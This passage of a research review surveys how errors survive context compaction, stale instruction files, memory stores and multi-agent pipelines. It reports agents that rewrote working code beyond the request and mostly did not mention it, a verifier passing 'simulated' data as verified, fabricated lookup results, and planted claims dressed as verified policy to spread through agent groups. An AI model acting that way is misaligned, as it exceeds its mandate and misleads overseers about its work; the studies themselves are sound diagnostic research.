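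Both labels can also fit the same mistake. "Send Leslie the comma-separated movie list" is an invented plan, but it is wrong because it leaves out "as per their request".

The tasks also differ. A browsing agent's evidence exists mostly in its context, so a dropped candidate may be permanently lost, while an AppWorld agent can query the applications again and still has its instruction. Neither proportion should be treated as a general rate for other agents.

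### Which errors lead to which failures

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), working independently of the Slipstream team, tested how well twelve recent models compress an agent's history. They used 200 web search, coding and office tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, had each model shrink the history to about 10 percent of its length, and let the same agent finish from there. The agent could take only as many further actions as the original run had needed.

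On average the agent finished 56.7 percent of the tasks. It finished 68.5 percent with the best compressor, Claude Opus 5, and 46.0 percent with the worst. The strict limit on actions may explain some of the fall from 100 percent, since a run that needed one more action than the original counted as a failure even if compaction had lost no information.

Search agents did worse the later compaction came, with scores falling from 52.9 percent to 42.6 and then 34.6. Coding agents improved, from 64.0 percent to 72.7 and then 86.1. The reason seems to be that a coding agent's progress is also saved in the repository. When Chen and colleagues gave the coding agent the half-finished repository without a summary, it still solved 66.7, 58.1 and 71.9 percent of the tasks at the three points. On average, the summaries didn't help at the earliest point, where agents that had them solved 64.0 percent.

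The researchers then looked for six kinds of error in the summaries behind failed runs: critical omission, factual distortion, premature commitment (an open hypothesis presented as established), lost resolution, loss of progress, and distortion of the goal or its constraints. A single summary could contain several of these errors.

Agents repeated finished work 18.2 percentage points more often when the summary had a critical omission than when it didn't, and 13.8 points more often when it had lost the record of the agent's progress. When the summary distorted the goal or a constraint, agents committed to an answer without verifying it 10.5 points more often. Premature commitment appeared in 56.7 percent of the runs that ended early with a failed result and in 46.0 percent of those that used up their actions. For loss of progress, the figures were 55.2 and 44.6 percent.

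These associations come only from failed runs, so they don't show how often agents succeed despite the same errors. They do suggest that unsupported conclusions are more common than the Slipstream breakdown implies. Premature commitment appeared in about half of the failures, often alongside other errors, while only about one in ten failures in Slipstream's classification involved commission, alone or combined with omission.

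### How much survives at a given length

In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) measured how often compaction loses single facts. They gave models lists of invented drug measurements, such as a binding affinity of 47.3 for compound DRG-0042, and asked for individual values after compaction. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Compression | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus | GPT-5.4 |
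|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| 2 times shorter | 25 | 10 | 80 | 0 |
| 5 times shorter | 0 | 20 | 45 | 20 |
| 10 times shorter | 0 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 20 times shorter | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 scored higher at five times than at two, so the individual figures are noisy, but scores clearly fell overall. Lists like these are close to a worst case because no value can be worked out from another, whereas an agent's history is full of repetition that a summary can safely drop.

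The paper's most prominent result comes from a different test and is hard to believe. Zahn and Chana compressed 2,000 facts into about 3,000 characters, roughly 37 times shorter, and report that Sonnet 4.5 still answered 40 percent of 20 questions correctly. If that rate held for the whole list, the summary would have contained 800 facts in fewer than four characters each, but a value such as "47.3" takes four characters even without the compound's name. The result also conflicts with the table, where the same model scored zero after compression to only a fifth of the original length.

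A second experiment is closer to what agents do. Zahn and Chana placed 20 project rules in an 88-turn conversation, each mentioned once and each different from the usual default, such as a limit of seven retries instead of three. Of these rules, 91 percent survived one compaction, 62 percent survived two, and 46 percent survived three. By the third compaction the text was 31 times shorter, so the experiment can't separate the effect of repeated summarizing from that of greater compression.

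The loss was also more visible in the measurement experiment than in the rule experiment. When asked for a missing measurement, the model replied that it didn't have the information, but nothing alerted it to a missing rule, and it followed the default. An agent that has lost the seven-retry rule will write reasonable-looking code with three retries.

### Damage from repeated rewriting

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, held the source material fixed and varied how often a model rewrote its notes on it. Their notes are lessons for later tasks instead of a summary of one unfinished task, but the update works in much the same way, with a model reading its old text and producing a new version. (Whether such lessons correct themselves over time or bring old errors back is a separate question.)

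GPT-5.4 solved 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, without any notes. It then made notes from the correct solutions to those puzzles. When it wrote the notes in one pass from all the solutions, it still solved every puzzle. When it updated the notes after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to about 54 percent after ten rounds. (The paper's abstract gives 54 percent as the failure rate, but its results give it as the accuracy.) The solutions were correct in both cases, so the drop came from how the model updated its notes.

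Picking puzzles that a model has just solved every time exaggerates any later drop in accuracy, because some of those successes were luck. A larger test on 33 puzzles gives a better estimate of the drop. Accuracy was 58.5 percent without notes, 55.1 percent after the first round of note-taking and 38.5 percent after the tenth. Only the drop after the tenth round is larger than the normal variation between runs.

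To find out which part of the update was responsible, Zhang and colleagues restricted what the model could do when it added new material.

| What the model may do at each update | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2 |
| Only add notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0 |
| Add and delete notes, but not edit them | 64.0 |
| Only add notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Keep the raw solutions and write no notes | 76.6 |

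Forbidding the model to rewrite notes in place gained 6.8 points, and hiding the old notes as well gained another 20. On these figures, writing new notes under the influence of earlier, flawed ones did more harm than rewriting in place, so the table doesn't clearly support Zhang and colleagues' claim that rewriting is the most damaging single step. Deleting notes helped, presumably because it removed some of the earlier notes' influence. The model lost the remaining 6.6 points the first time it turned a solution into a note.

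During compaction, the compressor can't ignore the previous summary, because it has no other record of the earlier work. The same condition did the most harm in the experiment.

Stronger models and more freedom did not remove the problem. Zhang and colleagues let four models inspect, revise and delete their own notes over 400 steps. All four improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent without notes, 80 at its peak and 68 at the end. Only Claude Sonnet 5 finished above its starting point, at 48 percent compared with 40. Notes sometimes worked better than raw records, though. On AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 66 percent of tasks with all its raw logs in view and 74 percent with notes from one of the methods tested.

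### What the raw history can restore

An obvious precaution is to save the full history to a file before compacting it. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a design in which a recorder only appends to the original log and a separate program derives notes from it. If the notes are bad, the program can rebuild them from the log. A system that rewrites its only copy in place can't recover the details it leaves out.

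A saved log makes each of the errors in this section repairable in principle, because it still includes Tom as a candidate, the instruction to leave `b.py` alone, and the habit log with its yes and no answers. It also lets the compressor work from the original text each time instead of from its last summary, though this requires reading far more text. A rebuilt summary can still contain new mistakes. OpenClaw's compressor wrote unsupported plans even at the first compaction, when it had the whole history to work from.

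The log records what the agent saw and wrote, including its wrong guesses and file contents that have since gone out of date. The agent can't use the log to take back a text message. The log may help it restore the calls it removed from `b.py`, but somebody first has to discover that those calls should still be there.

An agent with access to the log also needs a reason to search it. The entry "Awaiting verification: Declan and Brian" and code with the default three retries both look complete, so nothing in the agent's context suggests that anything is missing.

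## Do agents notice when a file contradicts what they can see?

After a compaction, an agent may have nothing left to compare its summary with. A coding agent that reads an outdated instruction file can still compare it with the code it describes, which is in the same repository. Instruction files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md cover how to build and test a project, where its parts are, and which conventions to follow.

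### How often instruction files are wrong

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, ran an existing checker designed for README files on the instruction files of 356 public repositories. The checker picks out names of functions, files and other code elements, then searches for each one in the current code and in the code from when the instruction file first appeared. A name found only in the older version counts as stale.

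The checker flagged at least one stale name in 82 repositories, or 23.0 percent. One of the researchers inspected 50 flagged names and judged 32 genuine, 12 false alarms and 6 unclear. The checker also misses any reference that developers added to the file after its first version. Because false alarms raise the figure and missed references lower it, Treude and Baltes treat the 23 percent as evidence that such checks are feasible, not as a precise estimate. Only 1.3 percent of the individual references were stale, but each repository had about 51 that the checker could verify, so even a low rate leaves many repositories with at least one stale reference.

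Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, found a similarly low rate for file paths. They checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders in 3,346 projects, and for 5.3 percent of the mentions they couldn't find the file or folder. After reviewing a sample by hand, they estimated that 2.2 percent of all mentions were real errors and that the other missing paths were mostly examples and similar noise. About 56 percent of the real errors were already wrong when they were written, such as folders from a planned layout that nobody built, and the others had gone out of date.

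Developers fixed 61 percent of the lines that went out of date, usually in the same commit that moved the code. The remaining lines had been wrong for a median of 59 days when the study ended. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes one way this happens, "Init Fossilization", in which an agent generates the file with an initialization command and nobody reviews it afterwards. The paper quotes Anthropic's advice to review instruction files periodically and remove outdated lines, but a reviewer still has to recognize which lines are outdated.

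### Instructions that disagree with working code

In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a written standard along with working code that broke it. For example, the standard prescribed storing money as whole cents, while the code used floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors. In all 39 trials, the agents followed the standard on every decision where the two conflicted. They still followed it when the researchers swapped the two practices, so that the standard prescribed the worse one.

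The researchers then measured how often agents chose the better practice. They chose it in 100 percent of decisions with a correct standard, 33 percent with no standard, and 0 percent with a wrong one. The 33 percent result suggests that these agents were poor at picking up conventions from code even when no document contradicted it, so the wrong standard only had to override a weak influence.

In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) also recorded whether the agents noticed the conflict. They built 40 small Python projects, each with three to eight working modules, a passing set of tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. They created the conflicts themselves by writing each file to prescribe one convention and the code to use another, such as `print` in the file and `logging` in the code. Each feature required four or five choices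 between conflicting conventions, drawn from 16 kinds. Each kind of conflict was reversed in some projects, so a model's general preference for `logging` would not favour either the file or the code.

Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI's Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, each attempted every project four times, for a total of 320 runs. Two of the four attempts used the project as it stood. For the other two, the user's personal instruction file included an extra sentence telling the agent to follow the existing code wherever it disagreed with the documentation, and to point out each disagreement in its final reply.

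| | Claude Code | Claude Code with the sentence | Codex CLI | Codex CLI with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 100% |

Without the sentence, 649 of 720 choices (90.1 percent) matched the file. Claude Code noticed the conflict almost every time and followed the file anyway. In one reply it listed four modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code needed correcting.

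Codex CLI rarely mentioned a conflict, but it must have seen the difference in the 20 runs where it rewrote existing modules to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs. Xu and Wu restored the original test files before running them, so a consistent rewrite that also updated the tests could still have failed. But the request was for a new feature, not a rewrite.

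The sentence raised the overall share of choices that matched the code from 4.2 to 91.4 percent. This shows that agents will follow a rule about which source takes precedence, but not that they can work out which source is out of date, because the file was the outdated one in all 40 projects. The projects were small, and the agents worked on a single request with no user to ask.

### Does the file win because of where it appears?

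Xu and Wu attribute the result to how each source reaches the model. Claude Code inserts the instruction file, CLAUDE.md, near the start of the conversation, as part of a user message, under a heading that describes the contents as instructions to follow exactly. The code arrives later, as the output of a file-reading tool. Developers train models to rank user instructions above tool output so that a command hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. The same training would make the model rank an outdated line in CLAUDE.md above the code it once described.

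The effect of the extra sentence fits this explanation, since that sentence also reached the model as an instruction and changed the outcome while the outdated file stayed in place. Codex CLI doesn't use Claude Code's emphatic heading and followed the file even more often, so the heading isn't necessary for the file to have this influence. But the extra sentence might also have worked because an agent with no settled way of handling such conflicts will accept any explicit rule for resolving them. A more direct test would put the same outdated line in a document that the agent has to open with a tool, and see whether the line loses its influence. Xu and Wu didn't run that test, and Mohammadi and colleagues say their own trials can't separate authority from other causes, such as the order in which the agent reads the two sources.

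The file's authority also has limits. On choices about money and configuration, Claude Code followed the file less than half the time.

### When the code is the part that is behind

A user could reasonably object that an agent should follow the file even when the existing code contradicts it. Teams often write an instruction because they want new code to differ from old code, and an agent that copied the old code would repeat what the team wanted to change.

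Ghimire and Damian found that this is common. They checked 184 rules about which parts of a project may import which others, and confirmed that the code already broke 33 of them (18 percent) the day they were written. In 26 of those cases, all the offending imports predated the project's first instruction file. In one rule, a team banned imports of MUI, a library of interface components, and said it was removing the library. The code had 132 such imports when the team wrote the rule and 74 when the study ended. An agent given Xu and Wu's sentence might take those imports as the convention and add more.

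Agents can also err in that direction without such a sentence. *ContextCov* (2026) describes agents that copy common patterns from nearby code despite documented guidance against them, though it offers these cases as illustrations, not measurements.

Neither source should therefore always take precedence. Xu and Wu distinguish rules, such as running the tests before a commit, from descriptions, such as a statement that the project uses `print`. An agent should obey a rule, but it can check a description against the code. The two are hard to tell apart because developers write both as commands. "Use `print` for progress messages" could describe old habits or announce a new policy, and the code looks the same in both cases. Ghimire and Damian recommend that when the code doesn't yet follow a rule, developers say so in the rule and include the current exceptions and the direction of change.

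If the file leaves this open, an agent can defensibly follow it and report the conflict, as Claude Code did. The report helps only if someone reads it before accepting the code, and the next agent will still load the same line.

### When following the file produces an error

Code that uses `print` runs as well as code that uses `logging`, so nothing fails when an agent follows the wrong convention, but following a path to a folder that no longer exists can cause an error. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied three real outdated lines from active repositories: a command for running tests, the location of a piece of code, and a procedure for adding a component. In 732 runs, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed 22 bugs with each line left outdated, corrected or removed. The table shows how many runs used the old path.

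| Outdated line | Left stale | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Code location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The agents followed an outdated line more often when it spared them from finding their own starting point. With a vague bug report, they followed the stale procedure in 39 of 40 runs. When the report named the faulty function, they followed it in 16 of 40. In the code-location case, they found the right file within two calls and didn't need the line. This supports the idea that agents trust written records because checking takes extra steps, but that can't be the whole explanation. In 12 of the 16 runs where the report named the function and the stale procedure was still followed, Sonnet searched the old folder even though the report gave the function's current module. And in Xu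 and Wu's experiment, Claude Code had already read the code and described the conflict, so trusting the record could not have saved it any steps.

The failure of the test command was easy to miss. The agents usually sent its output through `tail`, which shows only the last lines. The shell then reported whether `tail` had succeeded, and it always had, even though the test program had found no folder and run no tests. In 64 of the 80 runs with the stale command, at least one test call ran no tests, and Claude Code marked none of these calls as errors. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check of the finished repair ran no tests.

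Most agents that used an old path soon noticed. Of the 133 runs that did so, 130 reached the right path, after a median of two further calls. Almost every run fixed its bug. On the test command, Sonnet needed about 7.8 tool calls with the stale line and 5.8 with the corrected one. Mehtiyev and colleagues couldn't detect a difference in the other cases.

Few agents passed on what they had learned. Only 21 of the 133 final replies mentioned the outdated path, and no agent edited the file or proposed correcting it. Whether Sonnet mentioned the missing test folder depended on when it found the problem. In one set of 20 runs, it usually found the problem while checking its repair, and it mentioned the folder in 17 of them. In another 20 runs, it found the problem earlier, while reproducing the bug, and never mentioned the folder.

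Mohammadi and colleagues conclude from their experiment that deleting an out-of-date convention file is better than leaving it in place. But deletion didn't help Sonnet with the test command. It still needed 7.8 calls, because without the file it had to work out how to run the tests.

### Contradicting evidence in failed runs

In these experiments the researchers knew in advance which line was wrong. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues instead started with 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems and looked for the earliest fault that led to each failure. Most runs came from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts at question-answering tasks. They excluded logs longer than 200,000 characters and worked through the others in batches until their budget ran out.

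A separate instance of Claude read each log in full and filled in 38 fields, tying every step it named to a place in the text. Wang and colleagues haven't measured how well these labels agree with those of people using the same instructions. Who&When includes human judgments of the decisive mistake in each run, and Claude's choice of the first fault was within one step of that mistake in 52 of 88 runs. In most of the other runs, Claude chose an earlier step.

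Half of the faults occurred within the first 18 percent of the run. In 71 of the 95 runs, the fault first corrupted what Wang and colleagues call task and knowledge state, which covers plans, evidence, summaries and an agent's own memory. Another 11 faults began in messages, handoffs and other state that agents share. In ten of these, a managing agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task. Forty of the 95 faults were wrong decisions made despite adequate information, and 25 were fabrications, such as a lookup result that no agent had obtained.

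In 68 runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the log before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in 7 runs. In 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. For example, a verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's input, but no agent mentioned it. Agents replanned, retried or otherwise responded to a problem in 34 runs, but none of these responses completely removed the wrong state, and only four removed part of it. Typically an agent changed its next action but kept the mistaken belief that had led to the previous one, so the same loop recurred in another form.

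These proportions are weak evidence of how often agents correct themselves. If an agent had found and removed the wrong belief in time, the run would probably have succeeded and wouldn't be in the collection. The 130 recoveries out of 133, by contrast, come from tasks that agents almost always completed. Some of the failed runs also ended early, so the agents lost any later chance to correct the error. In 55 percent of the 29 runs from the Magentic-One system, the surrounding program issued a final answer that no agent had written, typically after the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent.

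The 41 runs in which no agent mentioned the evidence are the best support for the idea that agents often overlook contradictions. But an agent may notice a contradiction without mentioning it, since Codex CLI rewrote whole modules without mentioning a conflict. In the 19 runs where an agent acknowledged the evidence, the agents behaved like Claude Code, although the evidence in those runs didn't contradict an instruction file. Position in the prompt is therefore unlikely to be the only reason a wrong belief survives.

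### Old and new facts in a memory

An agent has no code to check a memory store against. The evidence that a record is out of date may be another record, which may not obviously conflict with it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says they cycle to work every day and, months later, says they have broken a leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but it means the user probably isn't cycling to work now.

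Chao and colleagues wrote 400 pairs of this kind and placed them in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. Some pairs concern a single fact, such as a home in Seattle followed by a new lease in Portland. In others, as in the cycling case, a change in one fact undermines another. The researchers asked three questions about each pair. The direct question was whether the old fact still held. The second assumed that it did, for example by requesting a bicycle maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The third was an ordinary request that depended on the new fact, such as help planning a commute. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over both kinds of pair. LightMem and CUPMEM are memory systems that run on GPT-4o-mini, and CUPMEM is the researchers' own prototype.

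| System | Direct question | Question that assumes the old fact | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0 | 3.8 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 37.0 | 0.8 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMEM | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

Gemini scored 55.2 percent, the best of any model without a special memory system. The newest models tested date from early 2026, so later ones may do better. Qwen had the same gap between noticing and acting as Claude Code. When asked directly, it recognized 59 percent of the outdated facts, but it accounted for the change in only 31 percent of ordinary requests.

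The questions that assume the old fact are less convincing as a test. A user who asks for a maintenance plan because they ride every day may have recovered, and their message is newer evidence than the broken leg. Without these questions, Gemini would average 71.8 percent and CUPMEM 63.8, so CUPMEM's lead depends entirely on them. CUPMEM would still be far ahead of GPT-4o-mini alone, at 13.0. Some of the pairs are also debatable. In one, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in a boot, and the answer marked correct is that they no longer live in Portland, though they could be on holiday.

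LightMem's records show that a memory system can go wrong both when it retrieves evidence and when it stores it. For the direct questions, LightMem retrieved the new evidence 77.5 percent of the time, but it ranked the old evidence first in 88.2 percent of cases and the new evidence first in 5.2 percent. A question about cycling resembles an old record about cycling more than a new one about a broken leg. Earlier, when LightMem stored the new record, its search found the old one in 60.5 percent of cases, but it classified only 3.3 percent of those old records as needing an update.

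Deleting the old record wouldn't always be right either. *PACMI* (2026), which proposes a way to track which memories are still valid, points out that a memory can remain accurate as history after it stops being a good basis for decisions. The user did cycle to work, and may want to again once the leg has healed.

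## How far does one wrong entry spread through a group of agents?

In a group, other agents may build on a wrong entry, as they did with the guessed column name in the sales-report example. An outdated record about cycling, by contrast, misleads one assistant at a time.

Logs of failed runs leave out the errors that agents corrected in time, so researchers study spread with fault injection, an old method of testing hardware and software. They run a task normally, run it again with one deliberate fault, and compare the results. For the shop, they would give the same agents the same request twice, once with `buyer_ref` in the plan and once with `customer_id`. Agents vary from run to run, so the normal version needs repeating as well, or an ordinary failure can look like an effect of the fault.

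Four measures are useful here. Depth is the number of agents that an error affects, averaged over runs. The any-agent rate is the share of runs in which it affects at least one agent, and the all-agents rate is the share in which it affects every agent. The final-error rate is the share of runs whose end result is wrong because of it. These can diverge. If a tester catches the wrong column name after three other agents have used it, the depth is high but the result is right. If only the last agent misreads the plan, the depth is one and the result is wrong. (Some injection experiments, such as those on the blackboard system PatchBoard, test only whether the store accepts a faulty entry.)

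### A simple model of growth

As an invented example, suppose three agents read each entry, 40 percent of the agents that read a wrong entry adopt it, and each of those writes one new entry based on it. One wrong entry then leads to an average of 3 × 0.4 × 1 = 1.2 new ones. The next two generations average 1.44 and 1.73, and after ten generations the store contains about 32 wrong entries, counting the original.

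If only 20 percent of readers adopt the entry, the factor falls to 0.6 and each generation is smaller than the last. The expected total, including the original, is 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 entries. Epidemiologists call this factor the reproduction number, and 1 is the threshold between growth and decline. An error can therefore be contained even if readers accept one wrong entry in five.

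An error can die out even when the factor is above 1. At 40 percent adoption, if readers decide independently, there is a 22 percent chance (0.6³) that none of the first three adopts the entry. The chance that the error dies out at some point is about 56 percent. The average still grows because the remaining errors spread widely. An average depth can therefore obscure the difference between runs where the error didn't spread and runs where almost every agent adopted it.

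The model leaves out several things that affect how an entry spreads. Real groups are small, so growth soon stops for lack of new readers. Agents on a blackboard see the original entry alongside the entries derived from it, and may take the repetition as confirmation. They may also see a correct entry that contradicts it. Agents also differ in how much they write from one wrong assumption, so a planner can write ten lines where a tester may write none. The model also assumes that every reader is equally likely to adopt an entry, regardless of the reader's role or who wrote the entry, and that no one can correct an entry.

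### Four agents in a row

In *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, Wang (2026) tracked how planted content spread among four agents called Planner, Executor, Specialist and Validator. Each ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, with its own prompt and context. The planted content included false facts and preferences such as always recommending Python. Wang gave it only to the Planner, so it could reach the others only through messages, tool results or a shared registry of tools. A judge model decided whether each agent's output reflected the planted content.

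Only 100 of the experiment's 300 runs had no defence. The other 200 had a check at every handover between agents, using either reference answers or an anomaly detector.

| | No defence | Reference answers | Anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of agents affected | 2.34 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Any agent affected | 78% | 60% | 60% |
| All four agents affected | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Final output affected | 75% | 0% | 4% |

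In the 100 undefended runs, the judge found the planted content in the Planner's output 40 times, the Executor's 47 times, the Specialist's 72 times and the Validator's 75 times. These add up to 234, which confirms that the figure of 2.34 is the average number of agents affected. (The methods text instead defines depth as the position of the first affected agent after the Planner.)

Wang describes the rise from 40 to 75 as amplification by a factor of 1.9, but the table suggests two different patterns. The 39 runs in which all four agents were affected must be among the 40 with an affected Planner, so when the content appeared in the Planner's output, it almost always appeared in every other agent's too. In the other 38 affected runs, the Planner's output looked clean and the content appeared only later. Perhaps the Planner passed on a preference before there was a choice for it to affect.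 A plan may not name any programming language, so a preference for Python would show only when the Specialist chose one. If that is what happened, the content became easier to see as it passed between agents, rather than multiplying. Inspecting only the Planner's output would have missed almost half of the affected runs.

The Validator was affected more often than any other agent, so giving an agent the job of checking is little protection in itself. Checking against reference answers kept every final output clean, but Wang produced those answers before planting the content, and a real project rarely has correct answers to check against. At least one agent was still affected in 60 percent of the defended runs, so a clean final result doesn't mean that no agent was misled.

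The percentages are rough because Wang used only five scenarios, with 20 undefended runs each, so a change in one scenario could move any percentage by 20 points. A planted preference also differs from an ordinary error, since an agent can look up a column name but has nothing to check a preference against.

### A model of who reads whom

The four agents were arranged in a line, but in many groups agents read each other's work. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe a group as a directed graph, with an arrow from agent j to agent i if j's output becomes part of i's context. They count an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output states the claim or depends on it.

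Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim by round t. The model updates this probability as

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − ∏_j (1 − β s_j(t))]

where the product runs over every agent j whose output i reads. The first term is the chance that agent i had already adopted the claim and keeps it, with δ as the rate at which agents drop it. The second is the chance that it hadn't and does so now. β is the chance that one upstream agent that has adopted the claim passes it on in a given round. Suppose β is 0.4 and agent i hasn't adopted the claim. If two of the agents it reads have done so, it adopts the claim with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. If three have, the probability is 0.78. This adds two features that the simpler model lacked, since agents can hear the same error from several sources and growth slows as fewer unaffected agents remain.

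Xie and colleagues also derive a condition for early growth, βρ > δ. Here ρ is the spectral radius of the graph, which measures how strongly its arrows feed back into one another. It is 4 for five agents that all read each other and 2 for a manager exchanging messages with four workers.

For a one-way chain ρ is 0, because nothing an agent writes comes back to it, so the condition never predicts growth, whatever the value of β. But in the researchers' own calibration test, the tracer they planted in a five-agent chain had reached 92 percent of the agents by the last round. An error can reach every agent in a chain without any feedback, so the condition is a poor guide to how far errors spread in pipelines like Wang's.

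The calibration used a random codeword, such as `#TAG:ABC-1234#`, instead of a false claim. Five agents exchanged messages for five rounds, and Xie and colleagues counted an agent as affected if its output contained the exact codeword. The estimated β was 0.92 in the chain, 0.67 in the star (the arrangement with a manager) and 0.37 in the mesh, where every agent read every other agent's messages. The model's curves follow the data closely, but each fit adjusts two parameters to match four points. The fitted δ was close to zero in all three, partly because once every agent had repeated the codeword, the researchers counted the group as fully affected for the rest of the trial, which hid any later recovery.

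These figures measure how readily agents copy a string, so they can include agents that repeat a code without relying on it and leave out agents that rely on a wrong column name without mentioning it.

### The same groups with different errors

To test a more realistic error, Xie and colleagues planted a plausible but outdated notice about a move to a new data source. They put it in the system-level instructions of the first agent to act, then measured the share of agents that relied on it. In a separate test, they put a plain false claim in an ordinary message and measured how often it reached the final result. The three task sets covered data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge, and the table gives the highest rate among them.

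| Framework | Arrangement | Outdated notice: agents affected | Plain false claim: final results affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | chain | 89.2% | 3.3% |
| MetaGPT | chain | 100% | 46.7% |
| AutoGen | mesh | 100% | 5.0% |
| Camel | mesh | 100% | 0.0% |
| CrewAI | star | 100% | 3.3% |
| LangGraph | star | 100% | 11.7% |

In the mesh groups, the outdated notice affected every agent within three steps. In the star groups it reached the workers as soon as the manager adopted it, and in the chains it spread one agent at a time. The arrangement mostly affected speed, since nearly all the agents, including the reviewers, ended up relying on the notice. The groups had only three or four agents, though, so even reaching all of them took just two or three steps beyond the first agent.

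With the same frameworks and arrangements, the plain claim rarely reached the final result. The comparison is imperfect because the two tests used different errors and measures, and an error can affect several agents without surviving into the final result. But the gap is large enough to suggest that an entry's apparent authority matters at least as much as the number of agents that read it. In the simple model, authority raises the adoption rate, which can raise the factor from well below 1 to well above it.

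In a further test, Xie and colleagues presented the same kind of false claim as company policy, as something an administrator had verified, or as an urgent security fix. The claim then reached the final result far more often, in 76.7 to 100 percent of runs in every framework except CrewAI, where the range was 31.7 to 51.7 percent. An attacker would choose such wording deliberately, but an accidental error, such as an outdated line in an instruction file, can have similar authority.

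### Errors at the centre and at the edge

In a star, an error spreads much further when it starts with the manager than when it starts with a worker. When Xie and colleagues planted an error with the manager, the infection rate was 100 percent in both CrewAI and LangGraph. When they planted it with one worker, the rate was 15.9 percent in CrewAI and 9.7 percent in LangGraph. A worker's error has to get past the manager before any other worker can see it.

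The worker figures are oddly low, because one affected agent in a group of four is already 25 percent. An average of 9.7 percent means that the chosen worker often didn't repeat the error itself, unless the average includes steps before it acted. The supervisor in LangGraph also decides which workers to call, and may not have called that one. So the experiment probably makes managers look better than they are at filtering out errors that workers do make.

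A line in a plan file that every agent reads can spread as widely as a manager's message, even if a junior agent wrote it. If the line were moved into a worker's own notes, fewer agents would read it, but some agents that need the information would not see it.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct as work continues. When they corrected an error at step 2, 4 or 6, an average of 1.0, 2.9 or 3.9 earlier rounds, respectively, already contained erroneous content. The average had to rise, because later corrections leave more time for errors to accumulate. The increase shows that later corrections have more to clean up, but not that agents resist correction more strongly.

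### More branches, smaller averages

A branching discussion can make spread look smaller than it is. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied toxic language rather than factual errors, but their comparison of arrangements is still useful. They ran pairs of simulated online discussions that differed only in whether the first agent to reply was hostile or constructive. A classifier scored the toxicity of each later message by other agents from 0 to 1.

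With one hostile reply, the average score exceeded that of the constructive version by 0.268 in a chain, 0.107 in a tree, 0.034 in a tree with extra links between branches, and 0.025 in a tree with very wide branches. When the hostile agent replied repeatedly, the increases in the three trees grew to 0.225, 0.155 and 0.060, respectively.

These averages cover all later messages, of which the chain had about three, the ordinary tree about 38 and the wide tree about 30. Multiplying each average by the number of messages gives a total increase of roughly 0.8 for the chain, 4 for the ordinary tree and 0.7 for the wide tree, so by this measure the hostile reply did the most damage in the ordinary tree. Similarly, a low share of affected agents can mean either that an error reached few agents or that the group was large.

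Agents in these trees could see the whole conversation, so branching didn't hide the hostile reply from any of them. The other messages may have diluted its effect. The estimates are too uncertain to rank the arrangements firmly. The 95 percent interval for the ordinary tree (0.013 to 0.220) overlaps with those for all the others. A factual error may also spread differently from a hostile tone, because other messages could contain the evidence that refutes it.

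### Missing information and false information

In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) defined and tested a wider range of 15 fault types. They introduced the faults by changing prompts, rewriting an agent's latest output, or redirecting messages.

| Area | Fault types | How the researchers planted them |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | impossible plan; missing critical detail | GPT-5-mini rewrote the agent's output |
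| Reasoning | false or overstated claim | GPT-5-mini rewrote the agent's output |
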